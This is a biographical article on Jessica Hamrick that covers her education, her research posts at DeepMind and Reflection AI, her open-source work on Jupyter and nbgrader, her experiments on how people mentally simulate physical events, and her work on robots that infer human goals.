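# Jessica Hamrick: a career in cognitive science and AI research

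## Education, positions and open-source software

Jessica Hamrick is a computer scientist and psychologist who studies how people predict events by imagining them and has built artificial agents that do something similar. She is a member of technical staff at Reflection AI, a New York company that develops language models. Before that, she spent more than seven years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She also led development of nbgrader, a program instructors use to hand out and grade programming assignments.

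Mental simulation means predicting what will happen by imagining events unfold, as when someone looks at a badly stacked pile of plates and pictures it toppling. In AI, the closest counterpart is a world model, the part of an agent that predicts the results of an action. An agent plans when it uses a world model to compare possible actions before taking one. For example, a chess program plans by looking several moves ahead, using the rules of chess as its world model. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. Many agents learn this way without a world model, and researchers call those that use one model-based agents.

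### MIT and Berkeley

The table below lists Hamrick's degrees and positions. The entries up to 2019 come from Hamrick's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2019). The later ones come from short biographies that accompanied a talk and a podcast, so their dates are less precise.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 – June 2012 | BS, computer science and engineering | MIT |
| June 2008 – December 2009 | Undergraduate research assistant, Personal Robots Group | MIT Media Lab |
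| January 2010 – August 2012 | Undergraduate, then graduate research assistant, Computational Cognitive Science Lab | MIT |
| September 2011 – June 2012 | MEng, electrical engineering and computer science | MIT |
| August 2012 – October 2017 | PhD, psychology | UC Berkeley |
| May – August 2016 | Intern | DeepMind |
| November 2017 – April 2019 | Research scientist | DeepMind |
| From May 2019 | Senior research scientist | DeepMind |
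| By June 2023 | Staff research scientist | DeepMind |
| After June 2023 | Senior staff research scientist | Google DeepMind |
| By late 2026 | Member of technical staff | Reflection AI |

Hamrick grew up near Charlottesville, Virginia, and went to MIT straight from high school. Gerald Jay Sussman, co-inventor of the programming language Scheme, was her undergraduate adviser. Her first research job was in robotics, at the Media Lab. In January 2010 she moved to the laboratory of Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who builds computational models of human thought, where she began the experiments on how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. Tenenbaum also advised her master's thesis, *Physical Reasoning in Complex Scenes is Sensitive to Mass*. For a year from February 2010, Hamrick chaired the Student Information Processing Board, MIT's volunteer student computing group. The group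 won the Karl Taylor Compton Prize, MIT's highest award for students, during that year.

Hamrick earned a doctorate in psychology at Berkeley under Tom Griffiths, who studies human thinking as a set of solutions to computational problems. The thesis, *Metareasoning and Mental Simulation*, combined the MIT work on imagined events with metareasoning, which means deciding how much to think, and by which method, given that thinking takes time. Hamrick also worked with Berkeley roboticists in these years. One of their joint papers, on how a robot and a person can come to share a goal, won a Blue Sky Award from the Computing Community Consortium in 2017.

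Two fellowships funded Hamrick's doctorate. The university's Berkeley Fellowship paid tuition and a stipend from 2012 to 2014, and a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) covered the next three years.

In early 2025 Hamrick drew on this education to oppose the layoffs and cuts that then threatened the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Writing in Charlottesville Tomorrow, a local news outlet in Virginia, she argued that when a university loses grants, it can either employ fewer faculty and graduate students or find the money elsewhere in its budget. The first option leaves fewer people to teach undergraduates and supervise projects for schoolchildren, and the second puts outreach programmes at risk. Either way, Hamrick argued, fewer children in places like Charlottesville get the chances she had.

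Those chances included a children's programming class from the University of Virginia, a school robotics team that the university sponsored, an independent study with a member of Virginia Tech's self-driving car team, and mathematics classes at a community college. All three institutions receive public funds. Hamrick added the television science series *NOVA*, which the NSF funds, and her own doctoral fellowship. The fellowship has the clearest link to federal money because it paid her directly, although it covered three of the five years. The link is less clear for the school-age activities, since Hamrick did not trace the programming class or the robotics team to any particular grant.

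The article also makes an economic case. Most research money pays salaries, which researchers spend where they live. Hamrick cited an estimate by the coalition United for Medical Research that each dollar from the NIH produces $2.46 of economic activity. She conceded that research is often slow to produce benefits, and based the scientific case on gains that take decades, such as the halving of prostate cancer deaths over 30 years.

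### DeepMind and Reflection AI

Hamrick first worked at DeepMind as a summer intern in 2016, before finishing her doctorate, and joined it as a research scientist the month after leaving Berkeley. She was promoted to senior research scientist eighteen months later, in May 2019. By June 2023 she was a staff research scientist, according to the biography for her talk *Understanding and Improving Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and was still researching agents that build and use models of the world. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave her its best reviewer award in both 2017 and 2018.

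Hamrick's work appears to have shifted toward language models in her last years at DeepMind. According to her guest biography for the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Models of Mental Simulation*, her final title there was senior staff research scientist, and she helped develop reinforcement learning methods for reasoning in two of Google's language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5. Google launched Flash Thinking as an experiment in December 2024, then built the same reasoning ability into the whole Gemini 2.5 series.

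*Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, describes "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Earlier Gemini models began answering immediately, which limited how much computation they could use on a hard problem. The thinking stage can take tens of thousands of passes through the network. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use this extra computation well. The model attempts a problem and receives a reward based on the result. A program can check the answer for some tasks, such as mathematics, and a second model grades the attempt for others.

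The trained model sets the length of its own reasoning, but users can also set a budget in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. When the Gemini Team raised that budget, accuracy improved on tests of competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A larger budget also costs more and takes longer, so users have to weigh accuracy against cost and time.

Hamrick's doctoral thesis asked a similar question about people, but the resemblance is little evidence of a link. She claims only to have helped with the Gemini methods, and she neither names a particular one nor describes them as an outgrowth of the thesis. Her biography does show that the kind of system she worked on changed, from agents with world models to language models that reason in text.

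At Reflection AI, Hamrick is again working on language models, and describes the work to Data Skeptic as "reasoning and agentic RL for post-training". Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text, and RL is reinforcement learning. "Agentic" means the tasks take many steps and involve tools. For example, the model might have to find a fault in a large program, edit several files and run the tests, and the reward depends on the outcome.

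Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in March 2024. The company unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Eleven days later it released Beam's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, along with code for customizing it (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*), so anyone can download Beam, run it on their own machines and modify it.

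Hamrick worked on Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which Reflection published in November 2026, lists "Jess Hamrick" among its contributors. The list is alphabetical and assigns no roles, so it doesn't show which part of the model she worked on, but her stated job suggests it was post-training. As part of that stage, Reflection ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia processors, and Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks including software engineering, command-line work and web search. In the company's own evaluations, Beam kept improving as the amount of reinforcement learning grew, with no sign of levelling off.

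The exact date of Hamrick's move from Google to Reflection is unclear. In the science-funding article, which refers to news of February 20, 2025, she describes herself as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Charlottesville Tomorrow's *Author Archives* also places her at the laboratory's London office. She contributed to Beam, so she had presumably joined Reflection before the company unveiled the model in October 2026.

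### Jupyter, nbgrader and psiTurk

Hamrick's open-source work began with tools she used in her own research and teaching. By 2014, as a graduate student, she had used the programming language Python for six years, for everything from psychology experiments to a music player, according to *Jessica Hamrick*, her speaker page for that year's PyCon, a Python conference. She taught introductory Python in her spare time and contributed to IPython, a program for running Python interactively. IPython grew into Project Jupyter, whose main product is the Jupyter notebook, a document that opens in a web browser and combines text, runnable code and its results.

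Notebooks suit teaching because students can read an explanation, change the code beneath it and immediately see the result. They also create practical problems, which Hamrick faced in spring 2015 as a graduate student instructor for Berkeley's Computational Models of Cognition course. She led the conversion of its assignments from MATLAB, a commercial programming system, to notebooks. If each of the 220 students had to install Python and a set of scientific libraries on a laptop, some installations would fail, and the instructors would spend their time fixing them.

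JupyterHub removes that problem by running the notebooks on a central server. One person sets up the software for everybody, and students only have to log in through a browser. Hamrick maintained the server for the course. *Where We've Been*, a history of JupyterHub, draws on interviews with its developers. In it, Min Ragan-Kelley, who started the project with Brian Granger, recalls Hamrick's Berkeley teaching as its "first big user". According to the same history, about 16,000 people at Berkeley now use JupyterHub each semester.

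Each assignment for 220 students means 220 notebooks to hand out, collect and mark, and nbgrader automates much of this work. The instructor writes one master notebook with questions, model answers and test code, and nbgrader makes a student version without the answers. After the deadline, it runs the tests on each submission and records the marks, while a person marks whatever cannot be tested automatically, such as a written explanation. According to Hamrick's summary of a 2017 talk, which accompanies PyVideo's *nbgrader* recording, nbgrader can create and grade assignments by itself. Together with JupyterHub, it can also release them to students, collect the submissions and return personal feedback.

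Hamrick had worked on nbgrader for a little over a year when the first version came out. Her announcement, which PyUp reproduces, mentions that her own spring class and two classes taught by Granger had already used it. Hamrick warned that the tool was very new and had plenty of room for improvement. Berkeley gave her its Outstanding Graduate Student Instructor Award in March 2016.

Hamrick contributed to Jupyter, which is the work of many people, and led the development of nbgrader. Her CV lists her as nbgrader's "primary maintainer", the person with the main responsibility for a program's code, and O'Reilly Media's speaker page *Jess Hamrick* (2017) lists her as lead maintainer. Her role is not clear from the 2019 journal article on nbgrader, which lists Project Jupyter first and then fifteen people in alphabetical order. She was also the primary maintainer of some smaller programs, including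 nbflow and a set of libraries for Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating an unknown curve from a few points. Nbflow reruns a whole chain of notebooks with a single command, so that other scientists can reproduce an analysis from start to finish.

Hamrick was one of several maintainers of Jupyter as a whole. She joined the Steering Council, the project's governing group, in March 2015 and was still a member in June 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, gave the Project Jupyter team its 2017 Software System Award, which Hamrick lists among her honours. The award recognized the notebook system in general, not nbgrader in particular.

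Hamrick's role in psiTurk was smaller still, and she describes herself as a contributor. psiTurk lets psychologists run experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace where people do short online tasks for pay. A researcher writes the experiment as a set of web pages, and psiTurk advertises it on the marketplace, shows it to the people who accept and stores their responses. A study that might take weeks of laboratory appointments can finish much sooner this way, and another group can rerun the same code on new participants to check the result. The 2016 paper that introduced psiTurk to psychologists has nine authors, with Todd Gureckis first and Hamrick eighth. She also contributed to Wallace, a platform for experiments in which one participant's answers become the next participant's material.

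## Experiments on how people imagine physical events

Intuitive physics is people's everyday ability to judge how objects will move, fall or support each other. Early research suggested that people were bad at it. For instance, when psychologists asked people to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after its string breaks, many drew it incorrectly. But Kevin Smith, Peter Battaglia and Ed Vul later found that people did well when they had to catch the weight in a bucket instead, so people seem to know more about physics than their drawings show.

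The tower experiments that Hamrick began at MIT tested an idea that the psychologist Kenneth Craik first proposed in the 1940s. Craik suggested that the brain holds a working model of the world and that people predict events by running it, much as an engineer tests a bridge design before construction.

### Will the tower fall?

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that the mind has an "intuitive physics engine" that works roughly like the software that moves objects in a video game. Such software calculates where each object will be a fraction of a second later, then repeats the step from there, rather than solving equations for the whole motion at once.

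Their model of a person looking at a tower of blocks starts with a noisy estimate of the scene, because people can't see exactly where each block sits. It takes the true positions and shifts every block at random, typically by about a fifth of the length of its shorter side. It also adds a small random force, about as strong as a light tap, to represent a breeze or a vibration. An off-the-shelf physics program then simulates the effects of gravity, friction and collisions on the altered tower. The model repeats the process with new random shifts and averages the results.

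For the question "Will this tower fall?", the model averages the share of blocks that fall across simulations. If the tower collapses completely in seven of ten simulations and stands in the other three, the result is 0.7. A simulation in which four of ten blocks fall counts as 0.4.

The noise lets the model explain an illusion. Some towers stand but are so delicately balanced that almost any slight shift in their blocks would make them fall. Battaglia and colleagues included one of these, and people rated it among the least stable. The noisy model makes the same mistake, while a model with perfect information correctly predicts that the tower will stand.

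In the first experiment, 13 people rated each of 60 ten-block towers six times on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's answers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Without noise in the model, the correlation fell to 0.64. People were right only about 66% of the time, so the model did well partly because it reproduced their mistakes. Participants saw what really happened after each answer, which could have taught them the task. However, a separate group of ten who got no feedback gave nearly the same ratings.

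Four more experiments changed the question or the scene. The table compares the full model with versions that lack one ingredient.

| What people judged | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tower will fall | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| Which way it will fall | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Whether a tower of heavy and light blocks will fall | 0.80 | 0.63 (equal weights) |
| Which way a tower of heavy and light blocks will fall | 0.78 | 0.41 (equal weights) |
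| Which colour of block a bump will knock off a table, direction unknown | 0.89 | 0.68 (no obstacles) |
| The same, with the direction of the bump shown | 0.86 | 0.64 (no obstacles) |

The table-bump experiment was the hardest test, because the blocks varied in shape, number and arrangement, and some tables had raised barriers along their edges. Ten people took part, and another ten judged which way the plain towers would fall. When the model ignored the direction of the bump, its fit to people's judgments dropped only from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be due to chance.

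Battaglia and colleagues changed few of the model's settings between tasks. They set the amount of noise in the first experiment and kept it for the second. For the towers with two kinds of block, they fitted one new number, the weight ratio that people assumed between heavy and light blocks. The best value was 8, close to the true ratio of 10. For the bumped table, they raised the imagined force to match the bumps that participants had seen during practice.

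These results show that people's answers depend on position, weight, obstacles and uncertainty, as a noisy simulation's do. They can't show that anyone ran a simulation, since another process could give the same answers. Battaglia and colleagues tested one alternative, in which people judge from visible features such as the height of the tower, and it did worse than simulation in every experiment. That counts against the features they tried, but a more sophisticated shortcut could still explain people's answers.

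All three researchers designed the study. Battaglia and Hamrick ran it and analysed the data, and Battaglia and Tenenbaum wrote the paper.

### Which blocks are heavier?

If people can predict whether a tower will fall by simulating it, they should also be able to infer the blocks' relative weights from how it falls. *Inferring Mass in Complex Scenes by Mental Simulation* (Hamrick, Battaglia and colleagues, 2016) tested this with videos of towers made of five blocks of one colour and five of another. One colour was ten times heavier than the other, roughly the difference between steel and oak. Participants watched the camera circle the tower, saw it fall or stay up, and then chose the heavier colour.

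The model infers which colour is heavier by comparing two sets of simulations. Suppose a tower falls in 80% of the simulations in which purple is heavier and in 20% of those in which green is heavier. If the person sees the tower fall and had no earlier reason to favour either colour, Bayes' rule gives the probability that purple is heavier as 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

People also seemed to use the fact that every tower in the experiment would fall if one colour was heavy and stand if the other was. An observer who notices this can calculate the likelihood that the tower falls with purple heavy and stands with green heavy, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The likelihood of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability that purple is heavy then rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. People's choices fitted this calculation slightly better than the simpler one.

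In the first experiment, 81 people chose the right colour 81.9% of the time after seeing each pair of colours only once. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.93 with their choices, but this overstates how closely the model matched people, because both usually picked the right colour. When Hamrick and colleagues compared how often people and the model were right about each tower, the correlation was only 0.25, and the true value could have been zero. People's accuracy did vary consistently from tower to tower, since the results from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.69.

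When the researchers then replaced the simulated probabilities with people's ratings of whether the towers would fall, collected earlier in the experiment, the correlation for accuracy rose to 0.60. This is good evidence that people use the same knowledge to predict a fall and to infer a weight. It's weaker evidence that the knowledge takes the form of this physics engine, because the calculation works with any source of predictions.

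Hamrick and colleagues chose the towers from 6,000 candidates. They dropped those for which the model would favour the wrong colour and kept the 20 with the strongest evidence, so the experiment couldn't test whether people also go wrong on the towers that the model gets wrong.

Two further experiments kept the colours fixed so people could build up evidence from one tower to the next. In the model, the belief after one tower is the starting point for the next. Accuracy in the second experiment generally rose, but dropped between the 14th and 20th towers. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that people who were asked the same question repeatedly thought they were supposed to change their answer. So they ran a third experiment, with 401 people in the analysis, in which different groups gave their first answer after one, two, three, five or ten towers. People who saw more towers before their first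 answer were more often right, as the learning model predicts.

Hamrick ran these experiments, analysed the data and wrote the paper. She and Battaglia wrote the code for the model. Griffiths and Tenenbaum helped design the research and revised the text.

### How many simulations do people run?

People have about a second to imagine an event, so they probably can't run a noisy simulation thousands of times, as a computer can. Battaglia and colleagues estimated how many simulations people run per judgement from how much their answers varied, since an average of many simulations should vary less than a single one. Their estimate was three to seven. A similar analysis in the mass study suggested just one. Both estimates are indirect, because people's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to simulation.

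At Berkeley, Hamrick asked whether people always run the same number of simulations. In *Think again?*, Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015) proposed that people run more when the outcome is hard to predict. Their model uses the sequential probability ratio test, a stopping rule that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947. When a person judges whether a ball will go through a hole, each simulation in which it goes in adds one point to a score, and each miss subtracts one. The person stops when the score reaches an upper or lower threshold.

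With a threshold of two, a person stops after two simulations if they agree. If they disagree, the score returns to zero and the person continues simulating. This takes about 2.4 simulations on average when the ball goes in on 90% of simulations, and four when the odds are even. In the 90% case, the extra simulations raise the chance of choosing the more likely outcome from 90% with a single simulation to about 99%.

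To test this, the researchers showed 320 people a ball moving across a box for about three quarters of a second. A grey screen then hid the ball, and people pressed a key to say whether it would go through a hole in the wall. Depending on the scene, the ball went through the middle of the hole, just got in, just missed or missed by a wide margin, after bouncing off other walls up to twice. Each person judged 48 of these scenes.

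People were right 72.4% of the time and took about a second to answer. They took longer when participants disagreed about the outcome, as the stopping rule predicts. The model's correlation was 0.77 with their answers and 0.67 with their response times.

However, a rival model that always runs exactly one simulation did about as well, at 0.80 and 0.66. Both models fit response times mostly because they accounted for bounces, each of which added about 150 milliseconds. The models differed only when Hamrick and colleagues compared scenes with the same number of bounces. In those comparisons, the stopping rule's predictions still correlated with response times, at 0.45, 0.19 and 0.18 for zero, one and two bounces, while the single-simulation model's predictions showed almost no correlation. The evidence for a variable number of simulations therefore comes from a fairly small part of the variation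 in response times.

The paper doesn't list the individual contributions of its four authors, Hamrick, Smith, Griffiths and Vul. Its model of how people imagine a moving ball came from earlier research by Smith and Vul, who were at the University of California, San Diego. Vul, Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman had also argued that running only a few simulations is often best when each one takes time, because a person who decides quickly can make more decisions.

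### Metareasoning

In *Metareasoning and Mental Simulation*, Hamrick (2017) turned these questions into a general argument. Even if people can simulate, she argued, they still have to decide when simulation is worth using, which simulations to run and when to stop. She thought this problem was more important than whether people think in images or in something more like sentences, which psychologists had debated for decades. She analyzed each of these decisions in terms of the value of a computation, which is how useful its result is likely to be minus the time and effort it takes.

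If people make this trade-off, they should think differently when the rewards change. Hamrick repeated the ball experiment with bonuses for accuracy or speed and compared the results with those from the original, which paid no bonus.

| Bonus | Participants | Average response time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 0.99 seconds | 72.4% |
| For accuracy | 322 | 1.28 seconds | 73.6% |
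| For speed | 319 | 0.30 seconds | 65.0% |

When offered a bonus for speed, people gave up some accuracy to save a lot of time, much as the theory predicts. The model fitted their behavior best when it ran at most one simulation. The effect of the accuracy bonus is harder to explain. People took almost 30% longer but gained very little accuracy, and according to the model they spent longer on each simulation rather than running more of them.

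This does not rule out another theory that Hamrick discussed in the thesis, in which people run a single simulation each time and make it more detailed when the problem is hard. She doubted that this was the full explanation, because people would have to know how hard a problem was before simulating it. She thought people probably vary both the number of simulations and their detail, and that separating the two would require other measurements, such as eye movements.

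In another chapter, Hamrick studied how people choose which simulations to run. In a classic task, people see two shapes and decide whether they are the same shape at different angles or mirror images. They generally take longer when the angle is larger, as if they were turning one shape in their mind. But that doesn't explain how they know which way to turn it. Hamrick compared four models with the answers of 200 people. The best predictor of response times, with a correlation of 0.57, was a model that was given the correct rotation in advance and never made a mistake, so it can't be how people do the task. She preferred a model that tries the rotations likely to be most informative. Its correlation was at most 0.34, but it made some errors and its response times had a similar spread to people's.

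### The dispute with Marcus and Davis

The simulation model is one of many theories that treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both at New York University, argued that the success of these theories owed too much to choices that researchers made after the fact. If researchers report only the tasks on which a model works, and adjust its assumptions for each one, even many close fits are weak evidence about the mind in general.

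Marcus and Davis's test case for physics was the balance beam, a plank on a pivot with weights on either side. Their *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"* applied the same model to this closely related task. The beam is a sensible place to look for failures of the model because children often attend to the weights and ignore their distance from the pivot, a mistake that a simulation with roughly correct physics should not make. Noise in the simulation would produce errors mainly when the beam was close to balance.

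Their article came out three weeks before the tower paper, though Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum had published a first account of the idea in 2011. In the tower paper, Hamrick and her coauthors thank both critics for their suggestions.

Hamrick wrote *Relevant and Robust*, a 2015 reply to criticisms of probabilistic models, with Goodman, Michael Frank, Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Battaglia. They accepted that the criticisms were useful to consider, but denied that these revealed a systematic problem with the models.

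The experiments partly support both sides. The tower study used one model for five tasks and changed few of its settings, so a convenient choice of task is unlikely to explain its results. But all five tasks involved blocks that fall or get knocked over, and the mass study left out the towers on which its model would have failed. The evidence supports simulation as an account of how people judge this kind of scene. It doesn't establish that people use simulation for physical problems in general, and the pendulum drawings suggest that they sometimes don't.

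Davis and Marcus later added that simulation takes too much computation to explain quick judgements. Hamrick answered in the thesis that people need only a handful of simulations, but this doesn't address how much computation each one takes. A single run of the tower model tracks ten blocks that collide and push each other, whereas people can follow only a few moving objects at once, even when looking at them. Hamrick and colleagues had raised this problem in the mass study and left it open.

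In *The Capacity Limits of Moving Objects in the Imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman found evidence that people imagine moving objects one at a time. If so, people don't simulate the collapse of a ten-block tower the way the model does. They might simulate only the few blocks that seem likely to matter, or use a rougher method that usually gives the same answer.

Liquids raise the same issue, since a simulation of pouring water has to track many particles. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) extends the approach to liquids, but leaves open whether people switch to simpler, qualitative reasoning when a simulation would be too demanding. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) presents evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physical reasoning. That resource could be a simulator, but it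 could also be a set of general rules about how objects behave.

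## Robots that infer what people want

In the mass experiments, people watched a tower fall and inferred the weight of the blocks, which they couldn't see. At Berkeley, Hamrick and a group of roboticists gave robots the similar problem of inferring what a person wants from what the person does.

The problem is part of value alignment, which means getting a machine to pursue what the people it serves want. It is hard partly because instructions leave so much out. In a short article, Jaime Fisac, then a Berkeley doctoral student in engineering, gave the example of a person asking a robot to help make a sandwich. The robot has to work out what kind of sandwich the person wants and which steps to help with, and know not to wave the knife near the person's face.

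Hamrick and Fisac wrote three papers on such problems with the mechanical engineer Chang Liu, the roboticists Anca Dragan and Shankar Sastry, and Griffiths. Other colleagues joined them on individual papers.

### Inferring a goal from movement

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a robot is a better partner when it guesses where a person is heading. Participants played an online game in which they and a virtual robot had to clear five or six circles from the screen as fast as possible. Either player could clear some circles alone, but others needed both at once. The person clicked on a circle to send a cartoon figure to it, while the robot chose its own target. The two couldn't communicate.

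Everyone played with three robots. A "fixed" robot made a plan at the start and changed it only when it became unworkable. A "reactive" robot made a new plan each time the person reached a circle. A "predictive" robot made a new plan while the person was still moving. For half the participants, the game gave the predictive robot the person's choice of circle. For the other half, the robot had to infer the choice from the figure's movement. It used Bayes' rule and assumed that people usually move closer to their goal. The figure travelled along a curve, so early movements could mislead the robot, and its best guess was wrong about 27% of the time.

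The researchers recruited 234 people and analysed the data from 196. Each person played 45 rounds.

| Comparison | Time saved per round | Gain in rating (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot over fixed robot | 0.52 seconds | 0.72 |
| Predictive robot that inferred the goal over reactive robot | 0.47 seconds | 0.91 |
| Predictive robot that knew the goal over reactive robot | 0.69 seconds | 1.44 |

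The ratings combine answers to questions about trust, capability, fluency, contribution and how well the robot understood the person's goals. People also preferred the predictive robot when they had to choose one, and more of them chose it as the game went on.

So even a robot that often guessed wrong was more useful than one that waited to see what the person did. Liu and colleagues suggested that frequent replanning limits the damage from a bad guess. It also limits the damage from the robot's false assumption that the person would play perfectly after reaching the current circle. The robots were pictures on a screen, and participants chose each destination but not the path to it. The time savings also depend on the layouts, which the researchers chose because they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently on them.

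In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2016) reversed the problem. Their robot chooses early actions that make the rest of its plan easy for a person to guess, even if the route is longer. In an online experiment with 200 people, the model's predicted rates of correct guesses had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual rates. In a second study, 12 of the 14 people who worked with a physical robot preferred the predictable version to one that took the shortest route.

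### A game in which only the person knows the goal

In the circle game, the robot knew the team's goal, which was to clear the screen, and had to infer only the person's next move. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) addresses the harder case in which the robot doesn't know the goal. It builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced in 2016. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches an expert and infers what reward the expert is pursuing. The cooperative version makes the person and the robot partners who receive the same reward, although only the person knows what earns it.

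That gives the person a reason to teach. A robot that understands the goal is more helpful, so the person should sometimes choose an action for what the robot will learn from it. The paper calls such a person "pedagogic". A "pragmatic" robot expects this and interprets each action as one the person may have chosen to teach it. People do something similar in conversation. If someone says "I ate some of the biscuits", a listener infers that some are left, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

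In the formal game, the world is in a state s. The robot takes an action m, the person sees it and takes an action h, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. Both players receive a reward that depends on s, h, m and the goal θ. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less. The robot doesn't know θ, so it keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for every possible goal.

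Let Q(s, b, h, m, θ) be the total reward the team can expect, now and later, if the players take actions h and m. The probability that the person chooses h is then

P(h | s, b, m, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, h, m, θ))

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities of all available actions are scaled to add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choice gets closer to perfectly rational. Psychologists and economists often use this rule because people usually choose well but sometimes don't.

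After seeing h, the robot updates its belief in each goal with Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(h | s, b, m, θ) × old b(θ)

The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q, averaged over the goals it still considers possible and the person's likely responses.

Each equation depends on the other, because the value of an action depends partly on what the robot will learn from it, and what the robot learns depends on how valuable the action would be under each goal. The method solves the game backwards from the last step. At each step it looks for a way for the person to choose actions and a way for the robot to interpret them that are consistent with each other. The idea of looking for this consistency came from a 2014 model of human teaching by Patrick Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. The teacher in that model wants only to inform the learner, whereas the person in the robot game wants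 the task done and teaches only as far as that helps.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot prepare food in a kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach.

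For example, suppose the robot is 80% sure the person wants salad rather than soup, and the person can only wait or add spinach. For either recipe, suppose the better choice raises the team's chance of success by 0.44. With β at 5, the person is exp(5 × 0.44), or about nine times, as likely to make the better choice as the worse one. Someone who wants soup therefore waits 90% of the time, and someone who wants salad waits 10% of the time. When the robot sees the person wait, its belief that the person wants soup rises from 0.2 to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69, and it can start on the purée. With β at 1, the same wait would raise that belief only to about 0.28, because a careless person's actions are weaker evidence of what they want.

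A "literal" robot, which uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, someone who wanted salad could wait and leave the spinach to the robot, so the robot treats waiting as weak evidence that the person wants soup. In the paper's simulation, the person took the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic one made the soup.

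The researchers also simulated a version with four recipes, in which the robot began with no favourite. The table shows the share of meals that were correct.

| Simulated person | Ordinary method | Pragmatic-pedagogic method |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very erratic) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Neither test used human participants. The simulated person followed exactly the rule the robot expected, so the figures show how well the method works when its model of the person is right. In the table, both the person and the robot differ between methods, because the person under the ordinary method ignores what the robot believes. The rise from 46% to 97% therefore measures the combined effect of a person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching. The soup example is a cleaner test of the robot's part, but it is a single case.

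Fisac and colleagues pointed out two further problems. The first is that more than one code can work. If a person has a red and a blue button, pressing red could mean "bring the red object" or, if both players expect it, "bring the blue one". The second is that the calculation quickly becomes too large for realistic tasks. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and found that the simulated person still taught the robot in larger problems.

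The 2017 paper won its Blue Sky Award by placing second in a contest for visionary ideas at a robotics conference in Chile, according to Wright (2017), in *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track held at International Symposium on Robotics Research*. The contest had 15 entries and sought ideas outside the mainstream that would provoke debate, so the prize is more a sign of interest in the idea than proof that it works.

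Hamrick was the third of the paper's ten authors, after Fisac and Monica Gates. She was credited with a larger role in the two earlier papers, which list her, Fisac and Liu as equal contributors. Hadfield-Menell's group developed the underlying game, and Malik and colleagues continued the work without her.

### Do people act as teachers?

People can teach this way when they have a reason to. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people cross a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or deducted points. Some participants only had to reach the goal. Others knew that another person would watch their route, and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score on a different grid. The first group took efficient routes, while the second went out of its way to cross several safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth over them.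 Even a standard learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, learned more from the second group's routes.

But a robot that assumes people are teaching it can become too certain when they aren't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrated this with a robot that sees someone walk on a pavement and must infer whether the grass is allowed too. If the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker uses either surface equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, will therefore put the chance that the grass is forbidden at two in three if it starts undecided. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, will be certain that the grass is forbidden, and that certainty is unfounded if the person was just walking.

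Milli and Dragan, who was also an author of the 2017 paper, proved that this kind of mistake is never the better one to make. They ranked the four possible pairs from best to worst:

1. a teaching person with a pragmatic robot
2. a teaching person with a literal robot
3. an ordinary person with a literal robot
4. an ordinary person with a pragmatic robot

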